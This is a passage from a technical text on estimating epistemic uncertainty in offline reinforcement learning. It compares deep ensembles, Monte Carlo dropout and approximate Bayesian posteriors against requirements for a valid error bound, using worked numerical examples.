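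Lee and colleagues found that the formula accurately described the variation between real networks of finite width in their experiments. They also point out that the distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model, so it does not represent what someone should believe after seeing the data. Suitable random priors change this. As Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, explain, the variance then becomes

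Θ(x,x) − w(x) Θ(X,x),

which is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard probability model for unknown functions. The targets are missing from this expression as well.

### Finite width and large models

Networks of finite width have an additional source of spread because their features, the internal quantities that the last layer combines into an output, are a random sample that differs from one network to the next. Dern and colleagues isolate this effect in a simpler model with D fixed random features, where training adjusts only the weights of the final sum. D is larger than the number of records N, so the model can fit every record exactly. Training starts from an output of zero, so no remnant of an initial function is left after training.

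They prove that the average of infinitely many such models is identical to a single model with infinitely many features. The ensemble spread is therefore the typical distance between the predictions of a finite model and the infinite one. It measures how much the prediction would change with a larger model, while epistemic uncertainty concerns how much it would change with more knowledge.

If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance has a simple form:

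variance(x) = v(x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1).

Here v(x) is the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process, h is the function that the infinitely wide model would fit, and ‖h‖ is its kernel norm. Multiplying the targets by 100 now multiplies ‖h‖ and the spread by 100 too, so changing from dollars to cents is harmless in this model.

If every recorded target is 0, then h is 0 and the spread is 0 everywhere, whatever the true function does away from the data. This happens when a log contains only failed attempts at a task that gives reward only on success. The spread also depends on the number of features, which is unrelated to the data. With six records, going from 200 features to 20,000 makes the spread about ten times smaller, although the infinitely wide model's error does not change.

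Even the proportionality to v(x) fails for more realistic features. With the commonly used ReLU features, which output zero for negative inputs, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble variance and the Gaussian process variance differed substantially across the input range. They connect their theory to earlier experiments by Abe and colleagues on image classifiers, where ensemble variance correlated strongly with the improvement expected from a larger network.

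The dependence on size also appears in large networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses as models grow, in architectures from simple networks to Vision Transformers, a type of large image model. He proposes that a large network already behaves like an average over many smaller ones. If each ensemble member were an average of 100 independent sub-models, the spread between members would be a tenth of the spread between sub-models. As evidence, he split large networks into varied sub-models and recovered the missing uncertainty. But the size of the uncertainty then depends on how one divides the network, and a bound can't depend on that choice.

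### Shared and independent targets

In reinforcement learning, the dataset does not contain the targets for training a value network, or Q-function, which estimates the value of each state-action pair. The target for a record is the reward plus γ times a current estimate of the value at the next state and the action that the policy takes there. In an ensemble, each network can use its own estimate (independent targets), or all networks can use the same lowered estimate (shared targets), such as the ensemble mean minus the spread, or the smallest prediction.

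Most earlier algorithms used shared targets, which seem the more cautious option. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that they can have the opposite effect. Their analysis uses the infinite-width formula and a fixed policy. Let C contain the weights w(x) for every next state-action in the data, so that C describes how changes in the targets affect the estimates there. Let e be the remnant of a network's initial function at those next state-actions. Repeated updating multiplies each change by B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, provided that this sum converges. After many updates, the two methods subtract the following from the ensemble's ordinary estimate:

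- independent targets: the standard deviation of B·e
- shared targets: B × (the standard deviation of e)

A standard deviation is never negative, so independent targets always lower the estimate. But B can contain negative numbers, so the shared penalty can be negative and raise the estimate.

This can happen with just two records, A and B, in a linear model with γ = 0.9. Suppose raising the value at B's state-action by 1 lowers the estimate at A's next state-action by 0.8, because their features point in opposite directions. The remnant has a spread of 0.2 at A's next state-action and 1 at B's next state-action, which is unlike anything in the data. Shared pessimism lowers B's target by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which raises the estimate at A's next state-action by 0.72. After subtracting the local spread of 0.2, the estimate is 0.52 higher than with no pessimism. With independent targets, the uncertainty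 about B makes the networks' estimates at A's next state-action vary. If the two remnants are independent, the spread of those estimates is √(0.72² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.75, and pessimism lowers the estimate by that amount.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily this happens with randomly generated data. They ran 1,000 simulations using linear models, to which the same formulas apply. States and actions each had 30 dimensions, γ was 0.5, and each dataset contained five episodes of five steps. In 221 simulations, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one next state-action pair.

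They describe independent targets as always pessimistic, meaning only that the result lies below the ensemble's mean, but it can still lie above the true value. The rewards appear in the mean but not in either penalty, so changing dollars to cents again multiplies the error by 100 and leaves the penalty unchanged. The machine whose log contains no breakdowns is another counterexample. Running it always leads back to the same recorded state-action, where the remnant is zero. Every network converges to a value of 10 with no spread, although the true value is 5.26.

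Their experiments suggest that real networks can do better than the formula. In one, the state is a number between −1 and 1, the policy always moves right by 0.1, and there is a reward near the right end. They removed all records from the middle third. Uncertainty should be low to the right of this gap and high to the left, because a policy starting on the left has to cross it. An ensemble of 64 networks with 512 hidden units and independent targets showed this pattern. Shared targets also gave reasonable lower estimates in this problem.

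Ghasemipour and colleagues then varied the width from 32 to 32,768 units. When they used the weight scaling that the infinite-width formula assumes, the spread became very small and lost its useful shape as the networks grew. With a different scaling, which lets even very wide networks adapt their features to the data, the spread kept its shape. They suggest, without proof, that feature learning is the likely explanation. If they are right, the spread is most informative in networks that the formula does not describe.

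On harder benchmark tasks, where a simulated robot must find its way through a maze, ensembles with independent targets succeeded and those with shared targets failed, whether they had 4 or 64 networks. Larger ensembles helped most in the largest mazes. The number of standard deviations subtracted, four or eight, was chosen by tuning. When the data came only from expert behaviour, the method also needed a term that lowered the values of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones, because an ensemble trained without examples of poor actions cannot predict that they are poor.

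Training 64 separate networks takes a lot of compute, so they also tried ensembles whose members share most of their weights. These worked on simpler tasks but failed on the mazes under most settings. A theorem in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason. In the infinite-width limit, several outputs of one network are statistically independent even if they share all hidden layers, but this depends on the network not learning features. When a network does learn features, its outputs influence each other through the shared layers.

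### The match with the linear penalty

The best theoretical case for ensemble penalties comes from problems that are linear in known features, for which Jin and colleagues proved that a valid uncertainty quantifier exists. Describe each state-action by a vector φ of d known features, and let Λ be the sum of φφᵀ over all records plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. The penalty is

u(s,a) = β × √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ).

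The square root is large when φ points in a direction that few records cover. If each state-action pair has its own feature, as in a table, the square root is 1/√(n+λ) for a pair with n records.

Bai and colleagues show that the same square root is the standard deviation of a Bayesian posterior. They treat the update as a linear regression, with normally distributed noise of variance 1 in the targets and a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each weight. The posterior variance of the predicted value is then φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. If the ensemble members resemble draws from this posterior, the standard deviation of their predictions estimates the penalty apart from the factor β.

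On the 64-state grid with γ = 0.9, that factor would be about 21.5, because the penalty from Hoeffding's inequality was 21.5/√n and a spread of this kind would be about 1/√n. The ensemble's spread depends on n in the right way, but the multiplier has to come from the theory. Bai and colleagues cite a β that grows with the episode length and with √d, but in their experiments they tuned the weight on the spread rather than deriving it from a failure probability. The best values for recorded data were between 0.0001 and 0.01. These aren't directly comparable with 21.5, because they come from different tasks and from networks whose spread has another scale.

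Neural networks also do not extrapolate as regularised linear models do. In the linear model, the term λ constrains predictions where there are no data. Bai and colleagues found that the equivalent penalty on a network's weights did not do this, and that lowering the targets of recorded state-actions was also insufficient. They therefore added artificial training examples, each pairing a recorded state and an action from the current policy with a target equal to the network's present estimate minus a multiple of the spread.

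The paper proves that artificial examples can replace λ and preserve a valid penalty in the linear case, provided the examples cover every feature direction. But the proof requires each example's target to be the true Bellman update, which is the unknown quantity the procedure is meant to estimate. The paper acknowledges that such targets are impossible to obtain in practice, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm used in its experiments, even for linear problems.

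Their measurements do support using the spread to rank actions by uncertainty. On a simulated walking task, the spread was smallest for recorded actions, slightly larger when a little noise was added to them, and much larger for heavily altered or random actions. They reported reasonable performance with six or more networks.

### Diversity terms and the number of networks

Some algorithms need far more networks because they use the number of networks to control the strength of the penalty. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, studied SAC-N, in which all N networks share the smallest of their predictions as a target. If the predictions are normally distributed, the smallest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the smallest of ten is 1.5 below, and the smallest of 500 is only 3.0 below. When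 the spread is small, a strong penalty therefore requires a very large ensemble. SAC-N required 200 to 500 networks on the simulated hopping robot, but five or fewer were enough on datasets that recorded a learner's whole history of varied behaviour.

Their alternative, EDAC, increases the spread itself. Networks that agree at a recorded action will also agree at nearby actions if their predictions change in the same way as the action changes. EDAC therefore adds a term to the training objective that penalises similarity between the networks' gradients with respect to the action, so their predictions diverge as soon as the action departs from the recorded one. This reduced the number of networks used on the hopping tasks to fewer than 50, with marginally better performance. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benefit of this diversity as an empirical finding.

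Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, aim to reduce the number of networks further. They say earlier methods need 10 to 50, and warn that members of a large ensemble can end up making similar predictions. They keep a small ensemble but give each network a probability distribution over its last-layer weights, from which they can draw many value functions. A repulsive term pushes the draws apart at actions the current policy would take. For linear problems, their theory again recovers the square root of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ if the distribution over weights is the true posterior. In practice they use a normal distribution that ignores correlations between weights, which the true posterior usually has.

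A diversity term makes the penalty stronger for the same amount of computation. However, the designer chooses the term's weight, and a larger weight produces a larger spread from the same data, so the spread alone cannot show how much uncertainty remains given the data.

### Single networks that imitate an ensemble

The infinite-width formula lets us estimate an ensemble's variance without training the ensemble. In the version with random priors, the variance is Θ(x,x) − w(x)Θ(X,x). The second term is an ordinary prediction, w(x)·Y, with the targets Y replaced by the kernel similarities Θ(X,x). Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore train one network to predict how similar each recorded input is to x, and subtract its output at x from Θ(x,x). In the earlier case with one record, the target is 0.8, the prediction at x is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

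Training a new network for every x would be impractical, so they train one network on many values of x at once, with x as a second input. The result is approximate because the network has to generalise to values of x it was not trained on. In tests on detecting unfamiliar images and exploring a video game, the method performed as well as ensembles and sometimes better. In their 2026 paper, Zanger, Wu and colleagues prove that random network distillation, which scores novelty by prediction error, measures the same variance in the infinite-width limit.

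Neither method uses rewards or values to estimate uncertainty. Both therefore need little computation, and they make the limitation of the infinite-width formula explicit. A network trained only on the inputs gives the same uncertainty whatever function is to be learned from them.

### The checklist applied to ensembles

The spread of an ensemble's predictions is in the right units, but it fails the first requirement because it is not an upper bound on the Bellman error. It fails as a bound for the infinite-width version when rewards are in cents, for the random-feature version when the log contains only zeros, and for resampling when the log contains no breakdowns.

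The mismatch is more basic for the second requirement, a stated probability. That probability is over possible datasets, whereas the infinite-width formula treats the dataset as fixed and describes how predictions vary with the starting weights. A misleading dataset misleads every network, so training more networks only measures the spread around the wrong answer more precisely. Resampling imitates variation between datasets, but without a guarantee for state-actions with only a few records.

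Third, the bound has to hold at every state-action at once, and the spread measured with a small ensemble is not reliable enough for this. Zanger, Wu and colleagues show that, in the infinite-width limit, the variance measured with K + 1 networks follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. With five networks, the measured spread is below 42% of an infinite ensemble's spread at about one input in 20. To be 95% sure of not underestimating the infinite ensemble's spread at any of the grid's 256 state-actions, one would have to multiply the measured spread by about 10. With 64 networks, a factor of about 1.4 is enough. Either correction recovers only the spread of an infinite ensemble, which may itself be far below the error.

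The fourth requirement concerns value functions fitted to the same data. Independent targets, unlike shared ones, carry each network's variation through the repeated updates. But independent targets do not correct errors that all the networks make, such as the value of 10 for the machine that never broke down in the log.

Ensembles do meet the fifth requirement, because their spread is usually far below the trivial bound of 1/(1−γ) and differs between state-actions. For linear problems, the theory provides a multiplier β that makes a penalty of the same shape valid, but none of these results provides one for a network that learns its own features.

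## Estimating uncertainty with dropout and approximate Bayesian inference

An ensemble counts every trained network equally, and its spread depends on how the designer chose the starting weights. Bayesian inference instead counts each possible network according to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the data. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so practitioners approximate it, and dropout is one of the approximations that need the least computation.

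### Averaging over weights

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w that describes which values are plausible before any data arrive. A common prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution around zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the dataset D if w were the true weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

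p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w),

and the prediction at an input x averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2019) treats averaging predictions over the posterior distribution of the weights as the defining feature of the Bayesian approach, since ordinary training uses only a single setting of the weights. He also considers ensembles a rough approximation of this average. The standard deviation of the network's output under the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty.

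The smallest possible network has one weight, and its output is that weight. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation equals the weight plus normal noise of variance 1. After N observations with a mean of 1, the posterior has mean N/(N+1) and standard deviation 1/√(N+1). The standard deviation is 0.30 after ten observations and 0.0003 after ten million.

A prior can also allow for events missing from the log, which resampling cannot do. After ten runs without a breakdown, a Bayesian who started by treating all breakdown probabilities as equally likely would be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.24. At γ = 0.9, this gives a lower limit of 3.18 on the value of running the machine, compared with a true value of 5.26.

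### Dropout as an approximate posterior

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off when the network makes predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, passes the same input through the network many times with different units off. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the epistemic uncertainty. The method works on any network already trained with dropout.

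Their justification uses variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Here each member of the family has a set of weights M, and each unit's outgoing weights equal their values in M with probability p and zero otherwise. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising the divergence from the posterior is equivalent to minimising

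the average of −log p(D | w) over the family member + its KL divergence from the prior.

Estimating the first term with one random set of dropped units per record gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The second term becomes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. So training a network with dropout and weight decay also fits the approximate posterior, and each random pass uses a draw from it.

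The argument has a technical gap because the KL divergence between the approximating distribution and a normal prior is infinite. The approximating distribution puts positive probability on a weight of exactly zero, whereas a normal prior gives any single value a probability of zero. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) proposed in *Variational Bayesian Dropout* a different objective to deal with this. Gal avoids the problem in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, by using a prior over the finite set of numbers a computer can represent. Neither fix addresses how close the best approximating distribution in the family is to the posterior, and for a single weight it can be very far away.

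### A spread that does not shrink with data

Apply dropout to the one-weight network with a keep probability of one half. The output is w half the time and 0 otherwise. If the observations average 1, training minimises

½ (1 − w)² + ½ (1 − 0)²

plus a constant for the noise, and the best w is 1. The output is therefore 1 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 after ten observations or ten million. Many implementations double the weights that stay on, to make up for the dropped ones. Training then halves w, and the outputs are the same.

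With a single unit, the mean output is 0.5 even though the observations average 1, because no other unit compensates when dropout turns that one off. With K units whose outputs are summed, the fitted mean is K/(K+1) and the standard deviation is √K/(K+1), or 0.99 and 0.099 for 100 units. This standard deviation depends on the number of units, not the number of observations. With noise of variance 1, the true standard error is 0.32 after ten observations and 0.01 after 10,000, so the dropout standard deviation for 100 units is about a third of the true standard error after ten observations and about ten times it after 10,000.

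Ian Osband made this criticism in 2016. Two years later, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The lemma covers any architecture and loss function, and it shows that if the dropout rate is fixed, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but it means that a learner using dropout has the same uncertainty estimate whether it has seen a set of data once or a thousand times.

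The lemma assumes that the strength of the weight decay stays the same, but in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it should fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of records. Scaling it this way slightly worsens the problem for the one-weight network, since the spread is then 0.45 after ten observations and rises towards 0.5 as more arrive. Keeping the weight decay fixed also means that doubling the dataset doubles the noise variance that the model implies, because in their formula that variance is proportional to N times the weight decay.

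In the problem with one good action among a thousand, pessimism based on dropout's spread can fail to select the good action, even though that action has 10,000 records. Suppose a model has one weight per action, keeps each weight with probability one half and uses no weight decay. Each weight w then equals the action's observed mean, and the predicted reward and its spread are both w/2. Subtracting c times the spread from the prediction leaves a score of (1−c)w/2. If c is below 1, the highest score goes to the bad actions whose single pull gave a reward, because their observed mean of 1 exceeds the good action's 0.99. If c is above 1, the highest score goes to the bad actions with an observed mean of 0. At c = 1 all actions tie, so no value of c singles out the good action.

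Weight decay would help here by pulling the estimates for actions with one record towards zero, which would give the lucky actions w = 0.5. But the good action would then rank first even without a penalty on the spread, so the spread would contribute nothing.

Dropout's uncertainty estimates can also fail to grow where data are missing. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compares dropout with a Gaussian process and a small Bayesian network whose posterior was sampled. Each method was fitted to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with none from the middle of the range. The intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's intervals stayed nearly constant. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, dropout had large errors inside the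 hole but the same variance as elsewhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different starting weights restored most of the widening, but this amounts to an ensemble. The test problems were small, and the paper says that fully rejecting dropout would take further experiments.

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes dropout scores that fell within a fairly narrow range. Such scores might suffice for ranking inputs and picking the highest, but not for bounding the Bellman error, because that bound depends on the scores' absolute size.

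### Learning the dropout rate

The usual reply to Osband is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the rate has to fall towards zero as data accumulate. Trying out many rates takes a lot of compute, and is impossible for a learner whose dataset keeps growing, so they learn the rate by gradient descent together with the weights. To do this, they replace the choice between keeping and dropping each unit with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the rate. The objective contains a term that pulls the rate towards one half, and the strength of this term relative to the data falls as 1/N, where N is the number of data points.

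The lemma about duplicated data no longer applies, because N now affects the fit. In a test on a noisy straight line, Gal and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the layer. The pull towards 0.5 grows with the size of the network, so large networks need more data before their rates fall.

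The spread can be the wrong size even when it falls. The last column of the following table shows the results of applying this objective to the one-weight network, with the same prior and noise as in the exact calculation.

| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at ½ | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 million | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0 for any practical purpose |

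The learned spread goes from too small to far too small because dropout can only represent a weight as either w or zero. After 100 observations averaging 1, a weight of zero is almost impossible, with odds of about e^(−50), but 0.9 is still plausible, and no dropout rate can express that. In real networks, many units contribute to the output and the spread collapses more slowly, as the straight-line test shows. However, nothing in the method determines how fast it collapses, and Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference.

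A learned rate also applies to a whole layer, so it can reflect the size of the dataset but is not higher for state-actions with few records. In the thousand-action model, the mean and the spread are proportional to w whatever the shared rate is, so the ranking problem remains. Gal's thesis adds that choosing the rate by the variational objective can also make predictions worse. With one assumed noise level, the objective was best at a rate of 0.5, although the network predicted new data better without dropout. Gal suggested as one possible explanation that the network was too large for the amount of data, and the mismatch disappeared when he used a thousand times as many records.

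### Dropout in offline reinforcement learning

Using dropout for values adds the problem of carrying uncertainty from one state to the next. Suppose a state s₁ always leads to s₂ with no reward, and ignore discounting, so that both states have the same value. The value at s₂ is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ². If the model treats the value at s₁ as an independent normal variable with mean m and variance v, the average squared difference between the two is

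(m − μ)² + v + σ².

Minimizing this loss gives m = μ and v = 0. The estimate at s₁ then has no uncertainty, although the value of s₁ is exactly as uncertain as that of s₂. Osband and colleagues, who give this example, note that the failure occurs even when inference about each value is exact, and that most variational methods for reinforcement learning used this loss. An ensemble with independent targets avoids this problem.

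In *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021) acknowledge Osband's criticism but use dropout because it is simple. For each record, their algorithm takes the next state and an action from the current policy, runs the value network 100 times with dropout on, and computes the variance of the outputs. It then multiplies the squared error for that record by a constant β divided by this variance. Targets with high variance therefore have less influence on training. The policy's objective uses the same kind of weight, so actions with uncertain values contribute less to it.

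To test the variance, Wu and colleagues took 100,000 records from an expert at a simulated lunar landing task and removed those on one side of the landing site. The network's estimated uncertainty was higher on that side, whereas the variance in the curve-fitting test was nearly constant. They also report more stable training and better results than with the algorithm they modified.

But down-weighting a target does not lower it, so the result is not a pessimistic estimate. Suppose a state-action leads to two next states with equal probability, with targets of 2 and 8, both correct. The true update is 5. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the target of 2 and 1 for the target of 8, the weights differ by a factor of 100 and the estimate is 2.06. If the standard deviations are swapped, the estimate is 7.94, which is nearly 3 too high. When every record has the same target, the weights cancel,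 so the machine whose log contains no breakdowns still gets a value of 10.

The weight in the policy's objective can also favor uncertain actions, because it divides the value by the variance. A large variance makes an action less attractive when its value is positive, but it brings a negative value closer to zero and so makes the action more attractive.

### Whether the prior favours functions that generalise

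Better approximations would bring the spread closer to that of the true posterior. Gelada and Buckman, who co-wrote the 2020 claim about neural network uncertainty, questioned whether this would help. They argued in the blog post *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks* that the true posterior may itself be uninformative about new inputs.

If each of 20 state-actions has a fixed reward of 0 or 1, there are 2²⁰ possible reward functions. Suppose the prior gives them all the same probability. After 19 observed rewards of 1, two equally probable functions remain, one with a 1 at the last state-action and one with a 0, so the uncertainty about the last reward is the same as before any data arrived. If the prior instead splits half its probability between the two constant functions and spreads the rest evenly over all functions, the probability that the last reward is 0 falls to about two in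 a million after the same 19 observations. The additional confidence comes entirely from the prior, since the data are the same in both cases.

Gelada and Buckman's general argument has the same structure. Neural networks can fit almost any labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 by training them on random labels. So some network fits all the recorded data but is wrong elsewhere. The true function fits the data equally well, so the data don't change the relative probability of the two. If the prior gives them similar probability, the posterior does too, and more data of the same kind cannot help determine which is right at the new input.

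They suspect that the usual priors give good and bad solutions similar probability. A normal prior gives nearby weights similar probability, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values whether the labels are right or wrong. They label this argument speculation, and suggest that Bayesian networks may work in practice because the approximations do not reach the true posterior.

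Wilson replies that the prior over functions is what matters, and that a vague prior over weights does not make the prior over functions vague, because the architecture converts random weights into particular kinds of functions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, distinguish the range of functions a model can represent from how it distributes probability among them. A model's ability to fit random labels shows only that the range is wide.

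They support this with observations about images. Passing small photographs through a random, untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 54% to 71%. In random networks applied to handwritten digits, outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than outputs for different digits. They also estimated the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model's prior gives to a whole set of labels, and found that it fell as they replaced more of the correct labels with random ones. A Gaussian process whose prior favours simple functions by design could also fit random labels perfectly, so a model's ability to fit them doesn't show that its prior has no preferences.

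The argument from nearby weights also rests on the wrong comparison. A function's prior probability is the total probability of all the weights that produce it, so it depends on the volume of that region of weights as well as the density within it. If one region is 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 10⁴¹ times larger. *Why Neural Networks Generalise*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the related argument that the probability of a function under random weights falls roughly exponentially with its complexity.

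Wilson and Izmailov thus have the better evidence on whether standard priors distinguish between functions that generalise and functions that do not, at least for images. But Gelada and Buckman's conditional argument still holds, and they are right to ask for evidence that a particular prior is good. To bound an error, the prior has to assign roughly the right probabilities to value functions, which requires much more than favouring simple functions over random ones. Wilson writes that any prior "will certainly be imperfect", but argues that ignoring uncertainty would be worse. That is a good reason to average predictions, but it does not provide a bound.

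### How close the approximations come

Testing an approximation requires samples from the real posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), tried to get them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle sliding over the posterior density, and if it runs long enough, the particle's positions follow the exact posterior. Each step used the full dataset, which required 512 specialised processors. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the run was equivalent to over 60 million passes through the data.

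Averaging over networks sampled from the posterior gave better predictions than ordinary training and did about as well as deep ensembles. But on images with added noise or blur, the ensembles were consistently more accurate. The ensembles' predictions also differed from the posterior averages and were more confident. A method can therefore perform well without approximating the posterior, and a closer approximation did not make the networks more reliable away from the training data, where reliability matters most for offline learning.

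Lucius Bushnaq's forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* argues that the sampler had probably not covered the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran several independent chains of samples and compared the variation between chains with the variation within each. The chains agreed closely on predictions, with 91% of the predicted probabilities for the photographs passing the usual threshold, but disagreed strongly about some of the weights. Bushnaq argues that because the posterior is a distribution over weights, agreement on predictions is not enough to show that the sampler covered it. If one region of weights contains 99% of the posterior probability and another contains 1%, two chains that each spend half their time in each region will agree perfectly, but the average of their predictions will be wrong.

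The objection identifies a real limit of the test, and Izmailov and colleagues report that the chains do not mix perfectly in weight space. But Bushnaq's suspicion assumes that Bayesian updating should generalise at least as well as any other method. This holds on average if the prior is right, and the prior here was a normal distribution chosen for convenience. The poor results on corrupted images could come from the sampler, the prior or both. *Wide Bayesian Neural Networks Have a Simple Weight Posterior* describes a change of variables that makes sampling easier as the network gets wider, with up to 50 times as many effective samples. The sampling problem may therefore be easier to solve than the choice of prior.

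Approximations that need less computation can ignore the data. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for some networks, the best such approximation makes the same predictions as the prior once the network is wide enough. The theorem covers fully connected networks with normal noise of constant variance and an odd activation function (one where reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output), such as tanh.

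A network with one hidden layer shows how this happens. With M hidden units, its output at the input 1 is

f = (1/√M) × the sum over units k of v_k φ(u_k),

where u_k and v_k are a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and φ is odd with a slope of at most 1. Suppose the prior gives each weight mean 0 and variance 1, and the approximate posterior moves the means to a_k for u_k and b_k for v_k. Since the weights are independent, the mean of f is at most the sum of |a_k b_k| divided by √M. The KL term adds at least ½(a_k² + b_k²) to the objective for each unit, which is never less than |a_k b_k|. The mean output is therefore at most the total KL divergence divided by √M. At the optimum this total cannot exceed the prior's own average misfit to the data, because keeping the prior would otherwise give a better score, and the misfit does not grow with the width. If it is 100, a network with a million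 hidden units has a mean output of at most 0.1, whatever the observations were.

The exact posterior does not have this defect. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that as the network gets wider, it converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process, which does depend on the data. The failure comes from forcing the weights to be independent. Coker and colleagues say their bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size, and that the result need not hold when the activation function is not odd. Farquhar, Smith and Gal, in *Liberty or Depth*, prove that deep networks with independent weights can produce distributions over functions similar to those of shallower networks with correlated weights. Their result concerns which distributions independent weights can represent, and the optimisation may still select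 a poor one.

Mean-field approximations can also underestimate uncertainty. On a small problem where Wilson and Izmailov could compute the posterior almost exactly, the mean-field intervals were far too narrow between clusters of data. Because the approximation can give either too much or too little uncertainty, multiplying its spread by a fixed factor would not give a bound.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, simplified the prior to avoid the need for approximation. They restricted the inner weights to one of up to 200,000 fixed random settings. For each setting, the last layer is a linear regression whose posterior can be computed exactly. The full prediction is a mixture of these regressions, with more weight on settings that better explain the recorded targets. The spread of the predictions therefore depends on the targets, unlike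 the spread of an infinitely wide ensemble.

The mixtures often had several separate peaks. If half the probability lies near a value of 2 and half near 8, and each peak has a standard deviation of 0.1, the overall standard deviation is about 3. An approximation that finds only one peak gives 0.1. In a second experiment, Fisher and Marzouk constructed inner weights that fitted the data equally well but made different predictions elsewhere. The spread of these predictions did not shrink as the dataset, the input dimension and the network grew in proportion. The discrete prior is artificial, and Fisher and Marzouk note that a continuous one might fill in the space between the peaks. Even then, an approximation based on a single peak would understate the uncertainty.

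### Correct on average over environments

Even an exact posterior offers a different kind of guarantee from an uncertainty quantifier. If we repeatedly draw an environment from the prior and then a dataset from that environment, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value 95% of the time. An uncertainty quantifier must hold with the stated probability in every environment its assumptions allow, where only the dataset is random. Statisticians call these average-case and worst-case guarantees.

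The difference can be large. Suppose an engineer believes that most machines are reliable and uses a prior for the breakdown probability q proportional to (1−q)⁹⁸, which has a mean of 1%. After ten runs without a breakdown, the posterior gives a 95% probability that q is below 2.7%, which puts the lower limit on the value of running the machine at 8.0. If the machine's true breakdown probability is 10%, its value is only 5.26. For such a machine, the engineer's upper limit on q exceeds 10% only when at least six of the ten runs end in a breakdown, which happens in fewer than two logs in 10,000. The calculation is exact, and the limit is still right for 95% of machines drawn from the prior, because only about three in 100,000 of them have a breakdown probability of 10% or more.

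The average-case guarantee still holds for a policy chosen after looking at the data, because the posterior already takes the whole dataset into account. With a correct prior and exact calculation, the optimizer's curse disappears, and there is no need to divide the failure probability among all candidate policies, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

The following table applies the five requirements to Monte Carlo dropout and to the ideal that it approximates.

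| Requirement | Monte Carlo dropout | Exact posterior with a correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the Bellman error | No, since the spread depends on the rate, the units and the weights | Yes, by taking a high quantile of the error under the posterior |
| Stated probability | None | Yes, but on average over the prior and not in each environment |
| Every state-action at once | No | Yes, if the limits come from the joint posterior |
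| Value function fitted to the same data | No, and squared-error training can lose the uncertainty about later values | Yes, because the posterior takes the data into account |
| Small enough to be useful | Often, but at a fixed rate it does not shrink with more data | It depends on the prior, and Fisher and Marzouk found cases where the spread does not shrink |

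## Scoring novelty by density or prediction error

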